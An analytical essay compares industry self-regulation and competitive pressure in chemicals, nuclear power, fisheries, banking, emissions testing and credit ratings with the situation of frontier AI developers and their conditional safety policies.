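King and Lenox measured improvement using the 1987 to 1996 reports on toxic emissions that plants must file with the US government. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each one is. A pound of the most toxic substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest.
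2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit that year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual emissions and this estimate.
3. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and recorded how the average changed from year to year.

A company therefore improved on this measure only if it cleaned up faster than similar companies. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The data better support the conclusion that membership did not speed up improvement than the conclusion that it slowed improvement.

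The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. The non-members' faster improvement is the opposite of displacement, although members had shown so little restraint that there was not much to displace.

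*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) controlled better for companies' decisions to join and had less favorable results than the earlier work. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year.

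Members did better on accidents, at least at first. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes earlier research that found 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents a year per 100 members' plants between 1988 and 2001, depending on the method. The paper's own data for 1995 to 2010 show no significant benefit, so either the gains came early or other companies caught up. A voluntary code may work better when a company already has its own reasons to follow it. An explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its equipment, whereas its neighbours breathe most of its emissions.

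### Who joined, and why

King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others in their branch, or if their branch was a dirty one. Economists call this adverse selection, where a scheme attracts the least desirable members because outsiders can't tell them from good ones. A company with a poor record had the most to gain from membership, which it could cite as evidence of good conduct after an accident or in court. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also received fewer planned government safety inspections than non-members.

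After joining, a company could enjoy these benefits while spending little on the codes, because nobody checked whether it followed them. But large companies and companies with well-known names were also more likely to join, probably because they had more reputation to lose. An AI safety pledge could attract developers for the same two reasons, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that they are careful.

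The trade association eventually tightened the programme in 1996 by introducing reviews by people from other chemical companies, but these were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. Li and colleagues describe an informal test by a campaign group, which telephoned 192 participating plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies the plants were supposed to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the test in 1998, two years after the reviews began, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the required information.

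From 2005, the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor every three years. Andrew King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that it had also designed a system for disciplining companies that broke the rules. He wrote that the changes seemed to be helping, but later studies do not support this.

- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions.
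- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

One reason may be that the auditors had little to enforce. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, the share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87 percent in 1988 to 25 percent by 2002, because the law had caught up. The auditors also certified a company's management practices, not its emissions. An AI audit that checked only whether a developer had followed its own written procedures would have the same weakness.

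### Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the American utilities that owned nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its founding chairman said that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", since an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this idea.

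INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other utilities. They run reactors themselves, so they know where to look for problems, and they can take good ideas back to their own plants. INPO gives each plant a numerical grade that the public does not see, but the utility's chief executive has to listen to the findings. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to blunt language, pressure from the rest of the industry and the effect of its assessments on insurance rates.

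GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) notes that INPO had no legal authority over utilities. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, could fine a utility or shut down its plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission INPO's assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that ignored its peers therefore risked regulatory penalties as well as embarrassment.

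Insurance gave utilities another reason to cooperate. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. Devanney, a pro-nuclear blogger, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He is partisan, but his account fits Ellis's remark about insurance rates. The chemical companies had no comparable duty to pay for one another's accidents.

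The utilities also had less to lose by being careful than AI developers do. Most of them had local monopolies when they founded INPO, and state regulators let them recover reasonable costs from customers. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs had to buy power elsewhere, but its customers could not leave for a less careful company. Careful operation made plants more reliable, too. The average American reactor produced less than 60 percent of its potential output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, although INPO was only one of the causes. An AI developer that delays a model gets a similar benefit only if the delay also improves the product.

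INPO's effect on safety is hard to measure because every operator joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and because the government tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Rees judged the scheme a great success, and Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that the United States has had no nuclear accident since it began. INPO says that every holder of an American licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant has always belonged. Decades of mergers have reduced its membership from several dozen to 22, by its own count. The scheme lasted throughout, so a group does not have to be as small as the AI frontier to sustain a demanding scheme.

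Newcomers are now testing that unity. Camacho reports that several reactor startups are reluctant to join INPO. One of them, TerraPower, joined in July 2026 and was the first advanced reactor developer to do so, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Startups with new designs and private investors have less in common with established utilities than those utilities have with one another.

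After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission proposed a similar body for the oil and gas industry. *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Morse's summary for the British rail industry, stresses that the commission wanted self-policing to supplement government regulation, not replace it.

### What a shared reputation is worth

The hostage metaphor suggests that one company's accident costs its rivals money. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested this on 735 companies with chemical operations. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they compared other companies' share prices over five days with the prices expected from the market's overall movement.

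| Period | Average loss to other companies in the same branch |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–89) | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | negligible |

A company that had an average accident itself lost about 1.4 percent of its share value. In the late 1980s, a company's shares could therefore fall almost as much after another company's accident as after its own.

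Responsible Care seems to have reduced this damage only when the accident happened at a member's plant. Non-members benefited from the reduction as much as members did, which made the programme easy to free-ride on. Barnett and King think the programme worked by reassuring people. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, met local officials and helped one another respond quickly to accidents. Barnett and King found no sign that fading memories of Bhopal explained the change, though a comparison of periods can't rule out every other cause.

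Together with the pollution studies, this suggests that the chemical industry repaired its reputation without cleaning up any faster. King and Lenox point out that fishers who take too many fish run out, whatever the public thinks. Chemical companies that pollute suffer mainly if other people find out and object, so they can protect themselves by changing public opinion instead of cutting emissions. A shared reputation makes companies careful about a danger only as far as outsiders can measure it.

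Larger industries may have more reason to found a common scheme, even if they find it harder to make members comply. As a rough illustration, suppose an accident costs the company responsible 1.4 percent of its value and every other company in an industry of equals 1.1 percent. With three companies, the one responsible bears 39 percent of the total loss. With 22 it bears 6 percent, and with 160 less than 1 percent. Its own loss is the same in each case, so its private reason to avoid accidents doesn't change. But a larger industry loses more in total from each accident, and each company has more rivals whose mistakes could hurt it.

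It is less clear whether AI developers share a reputation in this way. Customers can easily tell OpenAI from Google, and after an accident at one they might move to the other, which would then gain from its rival's carelessness. But Barnett and King cite research on American carmakers, which were also few and well known. It found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than the recalling company's.

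### Fisheries and forests

Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture or a fishery will ruin it unless a government controls it or someone owns it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people had shared a resource without ruining it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined shared resources on which between 50 and 15,000 people depended, some of which had lasted for centuries. The successfully managed ones tended to have most of the following features.

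- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most users have a say in changing the rules.
- The people who monitor use are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
- Users have a cheap way of settling disputes.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
- Large systems consist of smaller groups that run their own affairs.

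The list does not include a small number of users. One of Ostrom's examples is the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers worked from boats with crews of two or three. By the early 1970s they were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best places to fish. Over about a decade of trial and error, they developed a rota. Each September they listed everyone entitled to fish and all the good locations, spaced far enough apart that one boat's nets would not block the fish from reaching the next. They then drew lots for starting places. Each boat moved one place east every day until January, then one place west every day until May, so everyone had a turn at the best spots.

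The crews mostly enforced the rota themselves. A crew whose turn had come for a good location would arrive early and object to any boat that should not have been there. The other crews would support the complaint because they wanted the same protection on their own good days. But the agreement mainly settled who fished where, which is easier than persuading everyone to catch less. Fishers at Port Lincoln in Australia did accept lower catch limits, and King reports that their profits rose as a result. The fish they left in the water bred more fish for the same crews to catch later. An AI developer that gives up a month's lead has no such assurance that it will get the benefit.

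Amy Poteete and Ostrom reviewed studies of forest users in several countries in *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action* (2004) and found no simple effect of group size. Researchers had defined groups in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. The relationship was sometimes nonlinear, and it depended on the rules the group had made. Good management could also be a cause of group size, since more people may want to join a group that manages its forest well.

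Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal (2001) found such a curve among 28 village forest councils in the Kumaon region of the Indian Himalaya, where medium-sized groups were the most successful at providing forest guards. To see why, suppose a guard costs 1,200 rupees a month. Twenty households would each have to pay 60 rupees, which may be more than they can afford, while 80 would each pay only 15. With several hundred households, each share is tiny, but collecting the money and dealing with those who refuse to pay takes much more work.

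The lower end of this curve probably matters little for AI, because two or three frontier developers can easily afford inspectors.

### How much the number explains

The next table sets the AI frontier beside three of these cases.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators | Alanya fishers | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 130–160 companies | Several dozen, now 22 | About 100 | Two to four |
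| **Can they see a breach?** | Public emissions data, but no inspections against the codes | Yes, through peer inspections | Yes, from their boats | Releases are visible, internal work mostly is not |
| **How alike are they?** | Very mixed | Similar plants | Similar boats | Similar technology, different businesses |
| **Can rivals take what a careful member gives up?** | Often | Hardly at all | Not while the rota holds | Yes |
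| **Is there an outside threat?** | Public anger and new laws | A regulator that can close plants | Little | Public anger and possible new laws |
| **Can they punish or exclude?** | Expulsion, never used | Through the regulator and insurers | Through local pressure | Barely |

Nuclear operators were fewer than chemical companies, but they were also more alike, inspected one another, barely competed and had a regulator's backing, so nobody can say how much of INPO's success came from having few members. Alanya had nearly as many fishers as Responsible Care had companies, and the fishers kept their agreement because they could see one another and knew who was entitled to fish. This suggests that having few members helps mainly by making it easier to watch them and punish violations, and that a larger group can also keep an agreement if it has other ways to do both.

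Frontier AI developers are few, but they lack much of what usually helps a small group regulate itself. They can't see most of a rival's internal work, and they couldn't easily copy INPO's peer inspections. A nuclear engineer who inspected another utility's reactor learned little that could win customers from it, whereas an AI researcher who inspected a rival's training methods might learn how to overtake it. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both investigate companies and impose penalties. Independent evaluators could investigate AI developers, but only a government, an insurer or a large supplier could impose a serious penalty.

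American AI developers also face a weaker threat from government than nuclear operators did. Nuclear operators needed a licence that the government could suspend, but AI developers do not need one to train or release a model. A developer that fails an audit under the White House accord faces no penalty comparable to the closure of a reactor. Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another, as it did in the chemical industry.

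Exclusion works only at the frontier, where high costs keep most organisations out. Unlike the fishers of Alanya, who could stop a stranger from taking a place on the rota, the leading developers can't stop a foreign company or an open-weight developer from catching up. Companies that make or rent out advanced chips could refuse to serve a developer that broke an agreement, but they would be turning away some of their largest customers.

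## Competition and caution in banking, vehicle testing and credit ratings

Economists have come closer to isolating the effect of the number of companies in banking, vehicle testing and credit ratings, where they could compare how carefully similar firms behaved with more and fewer rivals. The chemical and nuclear industries differed from each other in too many ways to isolate that effect. New York garages with more rivals nearby were more likely to pass polluting cars in emissions tests. Credit ratings may have become less reliable as competition grew, though researchers dispute this, and the evidence on banks is mixed.

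### Banks with less to lose

In the 1980s every American bank paid the same rate to insure its deposits, however risky its loans were. A bank could therefore gamble with insured money. Its owners would keep any winnings, and the insurer would cover most of the losses. Yet the system had worked well for most of its fifty years, until major problems began in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, attributed the change to a fall in the value of a bank's charter, or licence. While competition was weak, a charter promised years of good profits, which a bank would lose if it failed.

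For example, suppose a careful bank earns 5 this year for certain, while a reckless one has an even chance of earning 20 or failing. If the bank fails, its owners lose only the licence, which is worth V. Being careful is then worth 5 + V, and being reckless is worth half of 20 + V, or 10 + V/2. If V is 14, being careful is worth 19 and being reckless 17. If competition cuts V to 6, those values fall to 11 and 13, so the owners do better on average by being reckless.

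Banks in the example become reckless because competition lowers the profit on future business while a gamble pays as much as before. Dividing the market among more banks would not have this effect by itself, since halving every amount in the example would not change the bank's choice. By the same reasoning, a price war between AI developers would weaken their caution more than a newcomer that took some customers but left prices unchanged.

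*Sources of Bank Charter Values* describes how Keeley studied a panel of large bank holding companies, measuring the value of a bank's licence as the ratio of the market value of its assets to their value in its accounts. Banks with higher ratios held more capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer. But a high market value can also reflect good management, which could make a bank safer regardless of competition.

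### Borrowers take risks too

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the evidence that competition makes banks riskier and called it "mixed". They also showed that, in theory, competition can make banks safer, because a bank with few rivals charges more interest, and a borrower who owes more has a stronger reason to take risks.

Suppose a business borrows 100. A safe project returns 120, while a risky one returns 132 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the business 15 and the risky one leaves it an average of 13.5, because the business repays nothing if the project fails. At 12 percent, the safe project leaves 8 and the risky one an average of 10. Competition that lowers interest rates can therefore make loans safer.

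However, a bank also needs the interest from good loans to cover its losses on bad ones. If it pays 3 percent for its money and charges 8 percent, it breaks even when 4.6 percent of its loans return nothing. If it charges 5 percent, it breaks even at only 1.9 percent. Martinez-Miera and Repullo, in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, combined this effect with the one on borrowers and found that as competition increases, the risk of failure generally falls and then rises, so banks are safest with a moderate number of rivals.

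In the model from *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, the banking system can become less stable even as each bank becomes more prudent. Thinner margins bring banks closer to failure, and banks may respond by choosing safer loans, but the safer loans reduce the risk of failure by less than the thinner margins raise it.

Jimenez, Lopez and Saurina (2013), in *How does competition affect bank risk-taking?*, tested these ideas on Spanish banks, controlling for the state of the economy and each bank's characteristics. They found support for a nonlinear relationship like the one Martinez-Miera and Repullo predicted when they measured competition by market concentration. When they instead measured market power directly, by the gap between a bank's prices and its costs, the results fitted Keeley's theory better, but only for lending.

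In *How does bank competition affect credit risk?*, Martín-Oliver, Ruano and Salas-Fumás (2020) examined individual loans to Spanish businesses from 1992 to 2007 and found that loans were safer where competition was stronger, as Boyd and de Nicoló's theory predicts. The banks were not necessarily safer, though, because competition also reduces what they earn from the loans that customers repay. The data also end just before the financial crisis, when many loans from Spain's property boom went bad. Since results conflict even within Spain, banking gives little basis for predicting whether a change in the number of AI developers would make them more or less cautious.

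### Garages that pass dirty cars

The evidence is much clearer for vehicle testing. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't undercut one another. A driver with a polluting car mainly wants a pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to return the next year. That matters because repairs and servicing can bring a garage over $2,000 a year per car.

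Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The average station had 1.6 others within 0.2 miles. Each extra station nearby was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher, after adjusting for each car's mileage, age, make and model, and for the area and year of the test. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so roughly one in every 80 cars that should have failed got through.

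Districts with many garages might simply have cleaner cars. To rule this out, Bennett and colleagues looked for groups in which competition should have a larger or smaller effect if garages were cheating.

| Tests | Change in pass rate per extra station nearby |
|---|---|
| Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles | −0.82 points |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier, which are easier to pass dishonestly | +0.25 points |
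| Cars from 2001 or later | None |
| Luxury cars | No clear change |
| Other cars | +0.11 points |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 points |
| Established stations | +0.07 points |

City governments and utilities run stations for their own fleets, so these stations have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby, which suggests that density alone does not explain the pattern.

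The difference between older and newer cars is even stronger evidence. The test reads a car's onboard computer. A mechanic can erase the faults it has stored, but this also resets the indicators that show whether the computer has finished checking the car. The rules allowed two unfinished checks on cars built up to 2000 but only one on later cars, so this trick was easier with older cars. Competition had an effect only on the older cars, whereas a general difference in how well drivers in different districts maintain their cars should have affected both groups.

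Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, so a garage had less to gain by passing their cars. New garages had more to gain from leniency, since they needed customers and 40 percent of them closed within a year. With no rival nearby, new garages were stricter than established ones, but they became lenient much faster as the number of rivals rose.

The first rival was associated with a rise in pass rates about three times as large as the average estimate implies, and pass rates kept rising up to the fifth or sixth rival. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have been failed if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles. They inferred the cheating from pass rates and did not observe it directly. They also caution that the results do not prove that competition was the cause, because garages choose where to open. The threat of punishment did not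 eliminate the pattern, although the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 in 2010 alone.

A garage that tests emissions strictly may keep few polluting cars off the road if their owners can go to a lenient garage nearby. An AI developer that withholds a capability its rivals offer is in the same position.

### A third rating agency

Credit ratings grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Companies pay the agencies that rate them and want high grades, while investors use the ratings for free and want accurate ones. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business. Another agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. The ratings business is a useful comparison for frontier AI, which also has very few developers.

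Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this difference in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to study how the two older agencies' ratings changed between 1995 and 2006.

- **Grades rose.** When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher. With stricter controls, it was one in nine.
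- **Grades revealed less about bond prices.** The link between a bond's rating and its yield was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high than where it was low.
- **Grades predicted default less well.** Where Fitch had 13 percent of ratings, companies that S&P graded as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it graded as safer. Where Fitch had 31 percent, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

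Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation resembles Keeley's. Accurate ratings take effort and annoy paying customers, but they build a reputation that brings in business later. Competition reduces the profit from that later business, so the reputation is worth less. Investors are also slow to discover poor ratings, because few companies default and a bond may run for 10 or 20 years. Becker and Milbourn add that a temporary boom could make lenient ratings more tempting, because profits during the boom are large relative to future ones. This could apply to AI developers if they expect their current growth to be brief.

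The default result rests on only 186 defaults, and the estimates could be biased because Fitch did not enter industries at random. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch tended to rate bonds that the older agencies had graded low, which should have hidden the rise in grades rather than created it. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. This makes the case that competition inflated grades much weaker than it first appeared.

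The effect of competition may also depend on which competitor gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch grew its share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The study also found evidence that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

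### When competition rewards quality

By contrast, competition seems to make share analysts, whose profit forecasts tend to be too optimistic, less biased. In 2010, Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk published a study of mergers between brokerage houses. When two houses that followed the same company merged, they often let one of their analysts go, and forecasts for that company became more optimistic relative to those for similar companies. The effect was strongest for companies that few analysts had followed before the merger.

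Becker and Milbourn say that analysts differ from credit rating agencies in two ways. The investors who use analysts' research pay for it indirectly, and analysts make short-term predictions, so investors soon learn who was right. Supermarket shoppers also get quick feedback, because they notice an empty shelf at once. Bennett and colleagues cite research that found supermarkets kept their shelves better stocked where they faced more competition.

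So competition tends to improve whatever customers can see and want. If an AI model deletes a customer's files, the customer will notice and may switch, so more rivals give a developer more reason to prevent it. But customers can't see whether a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, and switching to a safer developer leaves them almost as exposed to the danger. The New York driver is in a similar position, since repairing one car hardly changes the air the driver breathes. Although a catastrophe would hurt customers too, each of them has little reason to pay for caution.

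Future profits restrain AI developers less reliably than they restrain banks. A careful bank can usually keep its licence when a reckless one fails, whereas a careful developer could lose everything in a catastrophe that a rival caused. If each rival has an independent 5 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe, the careful developer's future profits have a 95 percent chance of surviving when it has one rival, but only a 63 percent chance when it has nine. With more rivals, it therefore has less expected profit to protect, even if competition has not reduced its margins.

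How a developer expects to earn those profits also matters. Keeley's banks would keep their profits as long as they survived, so they had a reason to be careful. In Gan's race model, only the business that a developer keeps whether or not it leads encourages caution as a bank licence does, while the prize for leadership gives developers a reason to hurry. Anthropic's market value probably reflects both sources of profit, but nobody knows in what proportion.

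Finally, a firm has less reason to be careful when the harm falls on others. Polluting cars mostly harm people other than the garage's owner, and bad ratings mostly harm investors. An AI catastrophe could kill a developer's own staff and ruin its shareholders, which gives the developer a stronger motive for caution than a garage has. But its financial motive is limited because its shareholders, like a bank's, can lose no more than their stake. An accident that destroyed the company and killed a thousand people would cost them as much money as one that killed a million.

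## What AI developers have promised and done

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety policies under which their precautions can depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic's policy sets out the conditions in the most detail, though an earlier version contained an unconditional promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risks. It matched each level of capability with the safeguards a model at that level would need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version still required Anthropic to have the stricter safeguards in place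 to deploy, or even store, a model that passed a danger threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

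The argument about pace is only partly convincing. If one of two leading developers pauses, the other sets the pace, but it isn't necessarily the less careful of the two. The argument is stronger when the frontier is crowded, because at least one of the developers close behind is likely to be careless.

Rivals were not the only reason for the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The federal government had shown little interest in safety. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards alone, since RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had managed the safeguards for its existing models alone and at a reasonable cost, so it kept its commitments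 to those safeguards unconditional.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

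Both can be right. The terms of the 2023 promise allowed it to be revoked, but much of its value came from people treating it as firm. In the race models, a developer's commitment makes its rivals slow down only if they believe it. Anthropic's revision gives them a reason to doubt the next unconditional promise from any developer.

### Which restraint depends on whom

The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 has an appendix on competitors. Much of it concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

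| What Anthropic commits to | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, or better ones | Nothing |
| Publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | Nothing |
| Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
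| Delay until its precautions are at least as good as its competitors' | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. |
| Make a significant effort to match a better safeguard, but not necessarily delay | It has strong evidence that one competitor uses the safeguard, and could match it at no greater cost. |

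Neither promise to delay applies when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is when a developer is under the most pressure to hurry and would find restraint hardest to maintain.

Both promises also weaken as the number of developers grows. With more rivals, it is more likely that at least one is close behind. It is also more likely that at least one is careless, which is enough to release Anthropic. If each rival has an independent 80 percent chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that they all are is 80 percent with one rival, 51 percent with three and 13 percent with nine.

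Anthropic may already have reached the threshold at which this matters. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A document dated the day before said Anthropic's newest released model probably had not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold as early as July, though it agreed that their catastrophic risks were low at the time.

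Even if the threshold has been met, the promise to delay as the leader requires clear evidence that nobody else is close. In late November, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models had the same score on Epoch AI's index. The promise to match careful competitors would require strong evidence about the safety of each of them, and outsiders can see little of their internal work. So Anthropic probably has no duty to delay at present. It can still choose to, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in April, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

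### When every developer adds only a little

Before Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already said in theirs that their safeguards might depend on what other developers did. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said that it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. It would do so only if the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, it announced the change publicly, and its safeguards stayed stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind said in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

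OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless developer's sets a lower limit on them, but that limit tends to fall as the number of developers grows. If each rival's safeguards are equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 10, the weakest will average 5 with one rival, 2.5 with three and 1 with nine.

These clauses rest on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger beyond what other companies' models already pose. The argument is often correct, for example when an open-weight model already has the capability someone could misuse. But each release makes it easier for the next developer to argue the same thing.

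For example, suppose every model has an independent 10 percent chance of giving a particular attacker enough help to cause a disaster, and careful developers release a model only if it adds less than five percentage points to the total risk. They would hold back the first model, which adds 10 points. If careless developers release seven models, the total rises to 52 percent, and an eighth model adds only 4.8 points. Ten careful developers can then release one model each without breaking their rule, and the total rises to 83 percent.

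With three developers, the same rule would still stop the third, whose model would add 8.1 points. So when the frontier has only two to four developers, "we add little" is a weak justification for risks that each model creates separately. The justification is stronger when the risk is misuse of capabilities that dozens of organisations can already supply.

If Anthropic believes that the industry's total risk is high but justifies going ahead by arguing that it adds little to that risk, it has committed to publishing a comparison with its competitors, the benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the decision. These requirements make the argument more embarrassing to use, but they don't set a level of total risk at which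 the company would stop.

### Whether a good example spreads

Anthropic's leaders also claim that one careful developer makes the others more careful. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it works in recruiting. When someone accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

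If this is true, a good example can influence more rivals in a larger field. Suppose each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one developer's example leads each of its rivals to cut its own chance by a tenth. The total risk falls by 0.5 percentage points in a field of two, 1.6 in a field of five and 2.9 in a field of ten. In the field of ten, this slight influence on nine rivals reduces the total risk almost as much as eliminating the danger from the developer's own models, which would remove 3.2 points.

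The main evidence is that other developers imitated Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies have since added filters against biological weapons work that resemble its own. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies had published or updated such a framework by 2025.

Much of this could have happened without Anthropic's example, because all the companies were under the same pressure. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI's framework appeared that December. Google DeepMind's came out in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The frameworks' shared structure, in which capability thresholds trigger safeguards, is better evidence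 of Anthropic's influence, since companies could have answered a government request for a safety policy in many other formats. But the companies share advisers and hire one another's staff, so the idea could have spread without anyone copying Anthropic.

It is also unclear how far the copied frameworks bind anyone. Anthropic abandoned its firmest promise after two and a half years. OpenAI's first framework barred the company from deploying models above one level of risk and from further developing models above a higher level, regardless of what rivals did. The April 2025 version added an exception for what rivals do. Developers have kept publishing frameworks, which takes some staff time and does not by itself delay any models.

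The example may have had more effect through legislation. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and GovAI considers the voluntary frameworks a foundation for those rules. California's law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Developers can still rewrite their frameworks, so the law doesn't hold them to any particular level of caution.

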